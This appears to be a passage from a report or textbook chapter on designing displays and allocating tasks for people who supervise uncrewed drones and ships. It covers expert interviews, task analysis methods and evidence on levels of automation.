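Cook and Smallman applied this research when they interviewed their 27 experts on uncrewed systems. They asked about the tasks, the information that people and automation must exchange, and what the experts expected future automation to do, but not which displays the experts would like. Human factors specialists would choose the display format, using what is known about attention, memory and perception.

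Experience gives people knowledge of some things and not others. An air defence operator can explain that a change of altitude matters only when an aircraft drops below 10,000 feet, which a designer could hardly guess. But the operator may be no better than anyone else at predicting whether he or she would notice the drop on a particular screen. Nobody tells people what they have missed, so experience does not help them to notice it.

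Asking users how they expect automation to develop is more questionable. Someone who has flown drones for years knows where today's software fails, but that experience is only a partial guide to what software will do in twenty years.

### Operators' knowledge and participatory design

One objection to this method is that it gives designers too much authority. Operators know much that they would not think to mention in an interview, such as which reading tends to stick or which alarm everyone ignores. They also have ideas about displays, and the operators who added trend graphs to their mimics had found a weakness in the format and begun to correct it. Smallman and Cook consider such workarounds inadequate, but they pursue the same idea in their own designs. A rule against asking operators about format would have excluded some useful suggestions.

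Designers can also fall into naive realism. Smallman and St. John blame it on designers as much as on users, and note that human factors colleagues also expected instant replay to work. The inventors' own first test of Symbicons disappointed them. These results are a good reason to distrust anyone's opinions about displays and to test the displays on realistic work, but they don't give designers a special right to decide.

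Participatory design goes further by making future users co-designers. It grew out of Scandinavian projects in the 1970s, in which researchers worked with trade unions whose members faced new computer systems. In the UTOPIA project of the early 1980s, Pelle Ehn and other researchers worked with the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union on tools for laying out newspaper pages. They began with interviews and written system descriptions, which the workers found of little use. The work went better once both sides built mock-ups, some from cardboard, and the workers used them to act out their jobs.

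This is a reasonable reply to the practical part of the objection. People who try to do the job with a mock-up may reveal knowledge they could not put into words, and will discover some of the display's faults. This is very different from looking at a picture of a screen and saying whether it is appealing. Participatory designers also argue on political grounds that people should have a say in changes to their own work, a claim that experiments on response times cannot refute.

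Taking part in design does not necessarily correct users' overconfidence. People who used instant replay dozens of times did not give it up, probably because they never learned which changes they had missed. A mock-up session could mislead a design team in the same way unless someone counts the changes that users miss. Future users are also difficult to invite when their job does not exist yet, as with the supervisors Cook and Smallman had in mind. Today's drone pilots can stand in for them, but may defend a division of work that the new system is supposed to replace.

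The two approaches are easier to combine than the dispute suggests. Smallman and Cook were already refining their prototype for mission supervisors with military experts. Operators can propose formats and try them out, as long as the team chooses between them by measuring performance rather than by vote.

### Norman's case for designing around activities

Donald Norman helped to found user-centred design in the 1980s, but in his 2005 essay *Human-Centered Design Considered Harmful* he argued that designers had come to pay too much attention to particular users. A product that closely fits one group may suit others worse, and a team that grants every request ends up with a complicated, incoherent product. Sometimes a designer with a clear idea of the whole product has to overrule the users.

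Norman pointed out that cars, kitchen tools and musical instruments work well for people all over the world, although nobody developed them through formal studies of users. Their makers understood the activity, and people learned to use the result. Norman therefore proposed designing around activities, which are sets of related tasks with a common purpose. This approach still requires understanding people, and Norman acknowledged that it has much in common with human-centred design. The two approaches differ mainly in what designers study first and how readily they expect users to adapt.

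The first half of this proposal suits supervision. Norman complained that designers tended to perfect individual screens and neglect the sequence of actions that people carry out with them. The table of changes, which harmed performance in the experiment by Hodgetts and colleagues, is a good example. Its original designers had tested it on detecting changes, but the students had to defend a ship, which also meant deciding and acting under time pressure. Cook and Smallman's method is already close to what Norman recommended, because it starts from the work of supervising a mission and pays little attention to individual operators' preferences.

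Supervisors probably have less chance to adapt to their tools than drivers and violinists, who practise constantly and find out at once when they make a mistake. Supervisors get plenty of practice at routine monitoring and can probably learn to live with an awkward screen for that. But they may meet a particular emergency only once, with no opportunity to get used to a display designed for something else.

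## Task analysis: describing the supervisor's work

A task analysis is a systematic description of the goals, decisions and information involved in a job. Designers of supervisory systems do one early because they need to know the tasks before they can sensibly decide which to give to the software and what a screen should show. Methods vary, but most analysts follow similar steps. They decide which part of the job to study, read manuals and earlier studies, and draft a list of tasks. They then correct the draft with people who know the work, and break each task down until the description is detailed enough for the design decision.

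How much detail a task analysis needs depends on the decision it will inform. An analyst rewriting an emergency checklist has to know every button press. Those details would distract an analyst who wants to know what supervisors will watch over in twenty years, because the buttons will have changed.

### The interviews with 27 experts

Cook and Smallman restricted their analysis to monitoring and responding to problems during a mission. They left out planning, take-off, landing and the controls of particular aircraft. Over four months in 2012 they interviewed four groups of experts, and used what they learned from each group to prepare the material for the next.

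| Group | Experts | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| A Navy exercise | 1 | Corrected the draft list of tasks |
| A military test site for uncrewed vehicles | 5 | Corrected the revised list |
| A commercial drone supplier | 13 | Marked how far people or automation do each task now, and how far they should in about 20 years |
| A US Air Force training centre | 8 | Reviewed the information that people and automation would have to exchange to detect problems |

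Most of the experts had done more than one job. Twenty-two of the 27 had worked as vehicle operators, 19 as sensor operators and 11 as mission commanders. Their experience ranged from 1 to 14 years, on aircraft from the small ScanEagle to the large, armed Reaper.

The experts were unpaid volunteers with little time, so no group could have worked through the whole analysis. Two researchers met one or two experts at a time and gave them a draft to correct. The first draft was a set of sticky notes on a large sheet of paper, which made tasks easy to move and showed the experts that nothing was final. The researchers also toured control stations, watched live training and tried simulators, which let them see things the experts might not have thought to mention.

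Each stage of this sequence depends on the one before, which is a weakness. Six people checked the list of tasks, and the other 21 worked from the revised list. The experts added tasks to the draft as well as rewording it, but people find it easier to correct an item in front of them than to notice that one is missing. If the researchers and the first six experts overlooked a task, it probably stayed out of the analysis.

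### The role-task matrix

Cook and Smallman arranged the tasks in a grid they call a role-task matrix. Its rows are the three roles in a drone crew: vehicle operator, sensor operator and mission commander. Its columns are monitor, detect, assess and decide. The future supervisor, helped by automation, takes on all three roles. Sorting tasks by role makes it easier to plan this merger, because designers can assign the same rows to a crew of three, a crew of two or one person with software.

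The researchers worded the tasks to fit any aircraft, and usually described a problem to find instead of a quantity to watch. The sensor operator, for instance, has to "detect ongoing or anticipated problems with collection quality", which mostly means poor images. The interviews supported this wording. Operators monitored quality, but they were content as long as it stayed acceptable and did not try to get the best possible picture.

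The vehicle operator's row covers the aircraft and its surroundings.

| | The aircraft | Its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Its health and movement | The air and the ground |
| Detect | Present or expected problems with its health, movement or radio connection | Obstacles or events in its path that might affect its safety |
| Assess | Can I fix the problem, and should I? How severe is it, how much time is left, and what is at risk if the flight plan stays the same? | Can the aircraft avoid the obstacle? How likely is a collision, and what other routes are available? |
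| Decide | Continue, return to base for inspection or repair, manoeuvre differently, or try to regain the connection | Continue, manoeuvre around the obstacle, or plan a new route |

An alert on the Reaper shows how the columns relate to each other. The alert appears when the aircraft is not close to its assigned altitude, so the software has already detected the deviation, but the pilot has to assess the cause. In one mode, the aircraft prioritises speed and temporarily disregards its altitude, and it will correct itself. But the same alert appears if the pilot is saving fuel by not pushing the speed lever fully forward, and then the aircraft will not correct itself. The pilot has to check several other displays to find out which is the case before deciding whether to act.

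For the altitude problem, the matrix shows that the software helps with one column and leaves the next entirely to the pilot. A designer who had only a list of alerts might miss this gap and consider the problem solved. The system already has the data needed to tell the two cases apart, but does not combine it with the alert.

### Operators' work-arounds

Operators compensated for gaps like this in many ways, such as writing notes on their screens with dry-erase pens. A trainer of drone pilots told Cook and Smallman, "It feels like 90% of our training involves developing and teaching work-arounds". This was one person's impression, but other findings are consistent with it. Trainees had to memorise long procedures for simple functions. Colours meant different things on different systems, so skill with one console was of limited use on another.

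Work-arounds are valuable to an analyst because they reveal what people need without anyone having to explain it. For example, a pen mark beside a temperature reading shows that the operator cares about that figure and wants to compare it with an earlier value.

However, the marks reflect the needs of someone who operates a single aircraft. A supervisor could hardly keep pen marks up to date for ten aircraft, and may not need figures such as the oil temperature if software monitors them. But a supervisor will probably still need to see how things are changing. The designer therefore has to judge which of the operator's needs a supervisor will still have.

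The interviews also showed that people were doing almost all the tasks in the matrix with little help from automation. This was the starting point for deciding how to divide the work between people and automation in future.

### Hybrid cognitive task analysis

The matrix records which decisions a supervisor has to make, but not the steps that lead to them. Hybrid cognitive task analysis goes into those steps, and analysts can use it when no earlier interface exists, because it requires only a scenario and a list of the mission's goals. Macbeth, Cummings and colleagues, in *Interface Design for Unmanned Vehicle Supervision through Hybrid Cognitive Task Analysis*, applied it to a system called MAVIES. One operator supervises a cargo drone, which might deliver supplies or evacuate a casualty, and two scout drones that look for a safe route and landing site. The analysis had four steps:

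1. For the scenario overview, the analysts divided the mission into five phases, from receiving the assignment to returning to base, and listed 28 tasks.
2. They turned each phase into a flowchart of events. The charts had 91 blocks in all, including 20 decisions. Three monitoring loops ran throughout the mission, so that a problem such as low fuel could interrupt whatever the operator was doing.
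3. For each complex decision they drew a decision ladder, a diagram that alternates between what someone has to work out and what that person then knows.
4. They derived 50 awareness requirements, which state what the operator must perceive, understand and expect.

The ladder for choosing the cargo drone's route begins when the operator needs a route or learns that the present one is no longer safe. The operator sets limits, such as how close the drone may pass to hostile forces. The next steps are to evaluate how safe each route is now, how much time and fuel it would take, and how safe it is likely to be during the flight. The operator can then rank the routes and confirm one. The ladder also includes a quicker method, in which the operator picks a promising route, checks whether it is good enough, and looks at another only if it is not. Experienced people often decide this way when short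 of time, so a display that supported only the full comparison would suit them badly.

Traditional decision ladders do not specify whether a person or a computer does each step. Macbeth and colleagues added a symbol for steps that a person is unlikely to manage alone, such as weighing several routes by fuel, time and danger at once. Engineers then began to write the route-planning software to suit the display. Usually they write the software first, and the interface designers have to work with whatever information it produces.

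One awareness requirement also concerns the route. The operator must perceive the weather, the obstacles, and the number and movement of hostile forces, understand whether these make the route unsafe, and project how an unsafe route would affect the schedule. A designer can turn this requirement into parts of a screen much more directly than they could a cell in the role-task matrix.

The flowcharts are detailed, but they are based on a scenario that the analysts wrote themselves, and a real mission might proceed differently. Macbeth and colleagues do not report interviewing pilots or cargo crews. They say that future work would have to determine whether their process is better than a conventional one.

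### Hierarchical task analysis and predicted errors

Hierarchical task analysis is the most popular human factors method, according to *Hierarchical task analysis vs. cognitive work analysis* (2010). The analyst starts with an overall goal and divides it into smaller and smaller goals, down to single operations such as changing a ship's heading. The analyst also writes short plans that give the order of the steps and the conditions for doing them, for example "do 1, then 2; if there is a fault, do 3".

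Lynch used this method for an uncrewed ship that carries out environmental surveys while an operator supervises it from a remote control centre. The system was still in development, so Lynch based the analysis on training materials, design documents and observation of software tests. Three experts who had operated a prototype then corrected the analysis.

The operator has three goals at the same time: carrying out the survey, overseeing the ship's navigation and responding to alerts. These break down into 421 operations. Only 55 of them, or 13%, belong to a survey in which nothing goes wrong, and most of those are checks. The other 366 occur only in abnormal situations. This fits Bainbridge's account, in which automation leaves people with monitoring and the rare, difficult cases. The figures don't measure how operators spend their time, because on a quiet shift an operator might do only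 the 55 normal operations.

Lynch then looked for errors with the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA). The analyst classifies each operation as an action, a check, a selection or an exchange of information, and checks it against a list of errors typical of that type. For each plausible error, the analyst records the consequences, whether the operator could recover later, and how likely and serious the error is. The analyst then proposes remedies for the most important errors. For example, an operator who means to change the ship's heading might change its speed instead, and the remedy is to separate the two controls and label them clearly.

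This analysis identified 510 possible errors. The most common types were leaving out an action (166), doing the right thing to the wrong object (89) and leaving out a check (76). Almost all were unlikely, but 77 could have endangered the ship. Lynch condensed the most important errors into a list of 46, each with a remedy.

About half of these remedies include a prompt, such as a regular reminder to look at all the camera feeds. Each prompt is sensible on its own, but an operator who received all of them would be interrupted often and might start to dismiss them unread. SHERPA does not reveal this problem because the analyst considers errors one at a time, and Lynch acknowledges that the method neglects how errors interact. The analysis also did not identify the loss of the ship's communications, a well-known danger for uncrewed vessels. The ship responds to such a loss automatically, for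 example by holding its position, so the operator has little to do and few chances to make an error.

### Interviews about incidents

Some analysts start from particular events. In the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s, an experienced person recounts a difficult incident. The interviewer then goes back over it and asks what the person noticed and expected, and which other options seemed possible. Lynch used a related method to interview people who had operated uncrewed vessels, asking about the information they had, the actions they took, and the expectations they had formed from experience.

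One operator described losing data from the system that ships use to broadcast their identity and position. The vessel was where it should have been, but the operator no longer trusted the other information it was sending. The hierarchical analysis lists only one predicted error for a fault in this system, failing to tell the control centre's supervisor, and the remedy is a prompt. A prompt does not solve the harder problem found in the interview, which is working out which of the other readings are still reliable after one fault.

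Lynch found that the interviews produced broader design principles, while SHERPA produced remedies for specific tasks. But Lynch also found it difficult to get operators to describe their expectations in interviews, because people use expectations without being aware of them. Interviews may also be less useful for a very new system, which may have had few incidents to discuss.

### Work domain analysis and the abstraction hierarchy

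The methods described so far record what people do or might do. Work domain analysis describes the system they act on: its purposes, its parts and the constraints on its behaviour. *Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2018), a blog post on this difference, opens with the economist Herbert Simon's remark that an ant's behaviour seems complex mainly because its surroundings are complex. A task analyst would record the ant's path, while a work domain analyst would describe the ground, and that description would also be useful for paths no ant has taken yet.

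Analysts usually describe a work domain with an abstraction hierarchy, a method that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed for industrial systems. The hierarchy describes the same system at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical parts. Analysts look at the level above to find out why something is there and at the level below to find out how it works. The method also applies beyond machinery, and Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan explain it in *Work Domain Analysis* with the example of a home.

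In *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (2026), Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich of the German Aerospace Center describe a hierarchy they built with military pilots. It represents the plan of a mission in which a fighter pilot manages several drones from the cockpit. The table compares it with a simple hierarchy for the drone with the overheating engine.

| Level | Drone with an overheating engine | Mission plan of Ernst and colleagues |
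|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Complete the mission safely | Expected success of the mission |
| Values and physical laws | Heat produced and heat removed; fuel left and fuel needed | Compliance with the objectives; level of risk |
| General functions | Propulsion, cooling, navigation | Tasks, timing and use of resources; risks to the fighter, its drones and friendly forces |
| Physical functions | What the engine, cooling fan and fuel pump can do | Flight and weapon performance |
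| Physical parts | The condition and position of each part | The condition of the engine, hydraulics and weapons |

A supervisor who learns that the first drone may not complete its mission can work down the table. The engine is producing more heat than the drone is getting rid of, so the cooling is inadequate. The fan may be turning too slowly, possibly because of a worn bearing.

The fighter pilot's display uses the same structure. In one example, it shows that the mission's expected success has fallen to 40%. The next level shows that the plan meets 60% of the objectives and carries an 80% risk, and below that a red icon shows that the danger is to the pilot's own drones. The top three levels are always on the screen, and pilots can open the lower two for more detail. Ernst and colleagues had not yet evaluated the display with fighter pilots.

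### Whether task analysis prepares supervisors for unforeseen events

In *Task Analysis, Cognitive Task Analysis, Cognitive Work Analysis* (1995), the engineer Kim Vicente argued that the usual methods of task analysis, including cognitive ones that focus on mental work, are seriously flawed because they cannot deal with demands that nobody anticipated. In *Wanted* (1999), Vicente recommended the abstraction hierarchy for this problem because it does not depend on particular events.

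The overheating engine shows why this criticism is strong. Suppose an analyst lists the known causes of overheating and the designers provide an alarm for each. If the engine then overheats for a reason not on the list, the supervisor may get no warning, or a misleading one. But any engine heats up when it produces more heat than it loses, whatever the cause. A display of that balance would reveal a blocked air intake, a broken fan or a fault nobody had imagined. The criticism matters more for supervisors than for most workers because supervisors are there largely to deal with events that the designers of the automation did not foresee.

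Analysts do not have to tie tasks to known faults. Cook and Smallman's task of detecting problems with the aircraft's health covers any fault, foreseen or not, but it is too general to tell the designer what information would reveal an unfamiliar one. Lynch's 366 abnormal operations are tied to known faults, because they come from documents listing the alerts and faults that the ship's designers had already thought of.

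Work domain analysis also has limitations. It works best where physical laws constrain the system, as in a chemical plant, where matter and energy are conserved. A drone mission also depends on the weather, other pilots and perhaps an enemy, and equations can't reliably predict how these will behave. The percentages on the fighter pilot's display are estimates from planning software, so if the software has overlooked something, the top level of the hierarchy will probably be wrong too.

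A description of constraints also does not show a designer what a supervisor will be looking at when something goes wrong. The crew of Watchkeeper WK050 had the altitude and rate of climb on their main display but were watching the video. An abstraction hierarchy would have confirmed that altitude was important, but this was already known. A step-by-step analysis of an aborted landing would have been more likely to expose the problem.

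Designers therefore have good reason to use work domain analysis to decide what a display must show, and task analysis to decide when and how prominently to show it. The drawback is that doing two analyses takes more work, and neither is ever quite finished. *Work Domain Analysis* (2024), another blog post, reports a proposal by Flach and colleagues that analysts should keep their results in a database and update it continually, because work changes with new technology and new demands. Experiments can measure how much supervisors gain in practice from displays based on work domain analysis.

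### Analysing a job that does not exist yet

When nobody does the job yet, analysts need a substitute for the people they would normally study. Cook and Smallman used operators of existing drones, and Macbeth and colleagues used a written scenario. Analysts can also consult people who do similar work in other fields. Lynch recounts that Veitch and colleagues consulted air traffic controllers and autonomous bus operators for *Design for Resilient Human-System Interaction in Autonomy*, a study of a shore control centre for uncrewed ships. The bus operators knew what it is like to supervise a vehicle that drives itself, and the controllers knew how to keep track of many craft at once, but neither group could say much about how a ship behaves in heavy seas.

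Analysts can also learn about a supervisor's work from accidents in similar systems. Lynch studied the Watchkeeper drone crash to learn about uncrewed ships, since crews of both have to understand a distant vehicle through a screen. Lynch notes that the comparison is limited because a drone moves in three dimensions and its crew has less time to decide.

Lynch combined these methods in a design framework for systems whose users do not exist yet. It has eight stages:

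1. Gather the existing research.
2. Analyse the tasks.
3. Study the likely users and the field they will work in.
4. Identify everyone else with an interest in the system, such as regulators.
5. Choose measures of performance.
6. Develop a design concept.
7. Test it.
8. Repeat the analysis for each new version.

The framework expands the cycle in ISO 9241-210, mainly by replacing the standard's two steps of understanding the context and specifying requirements with five. The extra effort makes sense there because a team that cannot observe users has to describe them from several incomplete sources.

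Seven developers of uncrewed ships reviewed a draft of the framework. Four wanted no changes. The others suggested separating the study of tasks from the study of users, and making repetition a stage of its own. New versions of a system sometimes went against recommendations from the analysis of the previous version. The review shows that the developers found the framework reasonable, but not that it leads to better control centres. Lynch had not yet tried the stages of developing and testing a concept, which would show whether the earlier analysis was useful.

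The reviewers' accounts of their own projects suggest that doing any such analysis would be an improvement. One said that human factors work "doesn't get done routinely". Another reviewer's team struggled to find guidance and ended up designing its interface "as an engineering HMI", meaning a human-machine interface built from the engineers' point of view. When projects ran late or short of money, managers cut back the workshops and trials with users. These are the experiences of a few people, but *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain*, a review of published research, also concludes that human-centred design for remotely operated ships lags behind the technology.

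### What present operators can say about future work

Cook and Smallman acknowledged that their experts, as present operators, did not know which missions and vehicles their successors would have and had little practice in relying on automation. But operators can describe their current work well, including which alerts are ambiguous, what they check before they believe a reading, and what they give up when time runs short. Much of this will still be useful, because a future supervisor who has to step in will face the same physical problem as today's pilot.

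Operators can tell designers less about work that arises only when roles are combined. A matrix based on crews with one aircraft each has no obvious place for choosing between two missions that need help at the same moment, or for remembering the state of one while dealing with the other. Nobody had done this work routinely in 2012, so interviews, however good, could not have shown how hard it is. Designers can learn more by having experienced operators supervise several simulated vehicles and watching where they run into trouble.

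In some fields, analysts no longer need a simulator to study supervisors' work. Remote pilots such as Trevor Wischnewsky at Flytrex now supervise up to ten delivery drones, and an analyst could sit beside them and compare their work with the predictions from 2012. Short, routine deliveries differ from military missions, and a company's current software will shape how its pilots work. Even so, the analyst could usefully start with the notes and marks these pilots make for themselves, which would show what the first displays for supervisors have left out.

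## Dividing tasks between supervisor and automation

Task allocation means deciding which tasks, or parts of tasks, go to the supervisor and which to the automation. The role-task matrix lists the work of a drone mission, but designers still have to decide who should do it before they design a display, because a supervisor who looks for engine faults needs different information from one who checks faults that software has found.

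Designers have followed three main rules for dividing tasks. The simplest is to automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the supervisor. This requires no study of people, but as Cook and Smallman point out, it defines the human role by what is left over rather than by what people do well. Bainbridge's ironies of automation are largely problems that result from this rule. The second rule is to compare people with machines and give each task to whichever does it better. The third is to plan how the supervisor and the automation will do a task together, and to judge the arrangement by their joint performance.

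Suppose a drone's engine is overheating. If designers automate everything they can, software that can read the temperature and fly the drone home will do both, and the supervisor will handle only the cases the software can't. If they assign tasks by comparing strengths, the software will monitor the temperature, because people get bored doing so, and the supervisor will judge whether the delivery is worth the risk. If they design the supervisor and software to work together, they must also work out how the software warns the supervisor and what the drone does if the supervisor doesn't respond.

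### Fitts's list

The psychologist Paul Fitts edited a 1951 report on air traffic control that contains the classic comparison of people and machines. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces the comparison's 11 statements.

| People surpassed the machines of 1951 at | Machines surpassed people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
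| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Researchers later nicknamed this approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Fitts and the other contributors were more cautious than the nickname suggests. They wrote that nobody could foresee the machines that engineers would build, and that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might also matter. More than thirty years before Bainbridge's paper, they doubted that people could successfully monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down, and they recommended giving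 people active work.

In 1962, Fitts recognised a logical problem with the comparison. Anyone who can describe exactly how a person does a task can, in principle, build a machine to do it at least as well. The human column therefore lists only what engineers cannot yet build machines to do, and following the rule eventually means automating whatever can be automated. Fitts came to call the attempt to make such a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

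De Winter and Dodou reply that the Fitts list includes human abilities that nobody can describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning. This is unconvincing because, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, machine learning is a form of inductive reasoning. Their main defence is better. They treat the list as a theory of why people have automated some tasks and not others, and it fits the history, in which routine work usually went first. But a designer cannot use it to tell whether the next allocation will leave the supervisor with a workable job.

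### Four stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered designers a more detailed choice. They divided a task into four stages of information processing, and designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For the overheating engine, the stages are:

1. Information acquisition: collecting the temperature readings and drawing attention to unusual ones.
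2. Information analysis: combining the readings with the distance left to fly, to estimate whether the drone can finish its delivery.
3. Decision selection: choosing whether to carry on, take a shorter route or return to base.
4. Action implementation: flying the chosen route.

Each stage has several levels of automation. At the decision stage, for example, software might list the options, recommend one, act once the supervisor approves, act unless the supervisor objects, or act without asking. A high level at one stage does not require a high level at the next. Software could diagnose the engine fault by itself and leave the choice of route to the supervisor.

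Under the model, designers judge each possible allocation mainly by its effects on people's workload, situation awareness, complacency (relying on automation without checking it enough) and skill loss. They then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action could do. The model gives no weights for these effects, so two careful teams could still reach different allocations.

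### Cook and Smallman's five categories

Parasuraman and colleagues wrote their approach for system designers, so in the second stage of their study, Cook and Smallman adapted it so that the 13 experts from the drone supplier could use it. They reduced the choices to five categories and introduced them with the example of a supermarket self-service checkout. They then worked through the task of detecting problems with a vehicle's health.

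| Category | What the automation does | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| Fully human | Does not detect faults | Monitors the vehicle and finds every value that is out of range |
| Human delegated | Gives an alert for every value that is out of range | Reviews all the alerts and decides which ones matter |
| Human supervised | Gives alerts for only some of these values | Approves or dismisses each alert |
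| Nearly autonomous | Determines which values are of concern | Can dismiss an alert within a set time |
| Fully autonomous | Determines which values are of concern | Cannot review or dismiss anything |

The categories are ordered by how much authority the automation has, but for a supervisor the most important difference may be between "human delegated" and "human supervised". A supervisor who receives every alert can notice the one that matters, if there aren't too many. If the software passes on only some alerts, the supervisor can reject a false alarm but may never learn about a fault that the software left out. The right to approve or veto does not help with a missed fault unless the display also gives access to the readings the selection was based on.

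The experts marked the current and the ideal future allocation on large printouts of the role-task matrix, using a different colour of highlighter for each category. The researchers gave them four criteria for the future allocation:

- Knowledge: does the task require long experience?
- Context: do the rules for doing it depend on the situation?
- Workload: can a person deal with one issue at a time, or does the task involve processing a lot of data and several issues at once?
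- Consequences: could a failure kill or injure someone, or would it be minor?

These criteria can conflict. Failing to avoid another aircraft has grave consequences, which is a reason to involve a person, but avoiding it may require a faster reaction than a busy supervisor can manage. The researchers did not tie the criteria to particular categories, so the experts had to weigh them for each task. The criteria also omit the time available to act, which may be decisive for someone supervising ten drones.

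### What the experts expected

The experts classed the vast majority of tasks in 2012 as fully human, including everything the mission commander did. Some of the vehicle and sensor operators' tasks, such as sorting data into types of alert, were classed as "human delegated". A few, such as keeping the camera steady, were autonomous.

The technology of the time only partly explains this. A US Defense Science Board report from the same year found that military drones made too little use of automation that already worked, including software for detecting faults and planning missions. A survey of current practice may therefore underestimate what automation can do.

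For the future, the experts used the full range of categories. They expected automation to do much to help detect and assess problems with vehicles and sensors. The detection tasks differed mainly in whether the automation would need a person's consent, act unless a person objected, or pass on its results independently. The experts wanted people more involved in choosing a course of action and in much of the mission commander's work, such as noticing events that might affect customer satisfaction. They also wanted people more involved as events became more critical.

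This pattern is sensible, but the researchers' instructions may have helped produce it. They told the experts that a human supervisor would always be critical, and reminded them that automation should assist people, not replace them. They also gave examples of existing or planned automation, several of which were forms of detection. An expert who believed that software would eventually make most decisions had little encouragement to mark the matrix that way. The 13 experts also came from one company and discussed their answers as a group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 13 separate opinions would be.

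The experts' allocation is more useful for showing which tasks they would be reluctant to give up than for forecasting technology. They knew which decisions could lose an aircraft, and that knowledge stays relevant even if they misjudged what future software could do. Cook and Smallman used the results only as a starting point for design, and they asked the experts to assume that the allocation could change with the situation.

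### Routine performance and performance after failures

Experiments offer a check on the experts' judgement. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two other researchers combined 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. They ranked each experiment's versions of the automation from least to most automated, counting both later stages and higher levels as more automation, and compared this ranking with people's results. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the outcome as a trade-off in which more automation improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked, but people did worse when it failed. This is called the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

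The table shows the average rank correlations, which would be +1 if a measure always rose with the degree of automation and −1 if it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

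The gain in routine performance is the most consistent result. The workload results were mixed, and in two of the experiments workload rose strongly with more automation. The drop in performance after a breakdown reflects how well people take over a task they have recently stopped doing. It is often described as a loss of skill, but laboratory experiments are too short to show skills fading over years of disuse.

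The harm seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. In experiments that compared automation on either side of this boundary, the correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown was about −0.90. The researchers therefore advised keeping people involved in decisions and actions wherever they might have to take over, which matches the preference of Cook and Smallman's experts. However, the figure comes from only two experiments, both of which shared authors with the meta-analysis, so it is a good reason for caution about automating decisions but not a reliable measure of the danger.

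A supervisor who keeps the decision can still be misled by mistakes at the earlier stages, like the people who followed a wrong diagnosis in Manzey and colleagues' experiment. For example, a person who chooses the drone's route based on a faulty engine diagnosis may have no independent reason to doubt that diagnosis.

### Evidence from more realistic work

Most of the 18 experiments tested students, who had far less experience of the work than professional supervisors. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. Their situation awareness improved as the degree of automation rose, and the researchers did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance after failures.

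Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. In the simulated failure, a valve in the plant failed to close, but the automation that supported the operators kept working. To measure awareness, the researchers asked which plant readings were important, which an experienced operator can know without knowing their current values. The study did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each group it could have missed a real difference. The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved in the process.

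The objection about the valve is the strongest, because the trade-off concerns failures of the automation itself. But supervisors also have to deal with plant faults while their automation is working, and the nuclear results are encouraging for that part of the job. Jamieson and Skraaning have argued more generally that data from simple tasks cannot predict performance in complex systems, which they regard as different in kind. If they are right, a designer has to test the particular control room and can't choose the best degree of automation from a meta-analysis alone.

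Two other studies suggest that the result depends on how tasks are divided. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that people in a complex control environment reported less workload as automation increased, during both normal operation and disruptions. Performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. Balfe et al. still thought that a middle level could provide much of the benefit, perhaps more cheaply.

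*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examined two kinds of automation used together in simulated air traffic control. The simpler one highlighted aircraft to direct attention to possible conflicts. The paper reports that having both could help when the more advanced automation failed but the highlighting remained reliable. If the highlighting failed too, people were worse at noticing the failure, apparently because they relied on it to know where to look. A simple backup is therefore most useful when it does not share sensors or software with the system it backs up.

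### The substitution objection

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) propose replacing the question of "who does what" with the question of how to make people and automation "get along together". Designers who use lists and scales to assign tasks treat automation as a substitute, as if they could move a task from a person to a machine without changing anything else. They argue that automation transforms the work, and people have to adapt their skills and routines to it.

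The fault-detection example supports them. When software starts to detect faults, the supervisor stops scanning the instruments and starts reviewing alerts, which is a different task with different errors. The supervisor may also have a limited time to dismiss each alert. The matrix has no rows for this new work because it describes what crews did before the software was introduced. An expert could choose a reasonable category for every task and still create a job in which the supervisor must answer twenty alerts within the same minute.

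The five categories avoid the crudest form of substitution, since each describes what both the person and the automation do. Parasuraman and colleagues also agree with part of the objection, writing that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and judging an allocation by its effects on people. The objection therefore applies most strongly to designers who stop once they have filled in the matrix.

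Engineers still have to know which functions to build, and De Winter and Dodou complain that theories about people and machines as partners do not tell anyone whether to automate a particular function. A practical compromise is to treat an allocation as a draft, analyse the job it would create, and revise it. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, which concluded that allocation is fundamentally a matter of exploring the trade-offs between alternatives. For instance, a team could compare a job in which the supervisor approves every change of route with one in which the supervisor only sets limits beforehand.

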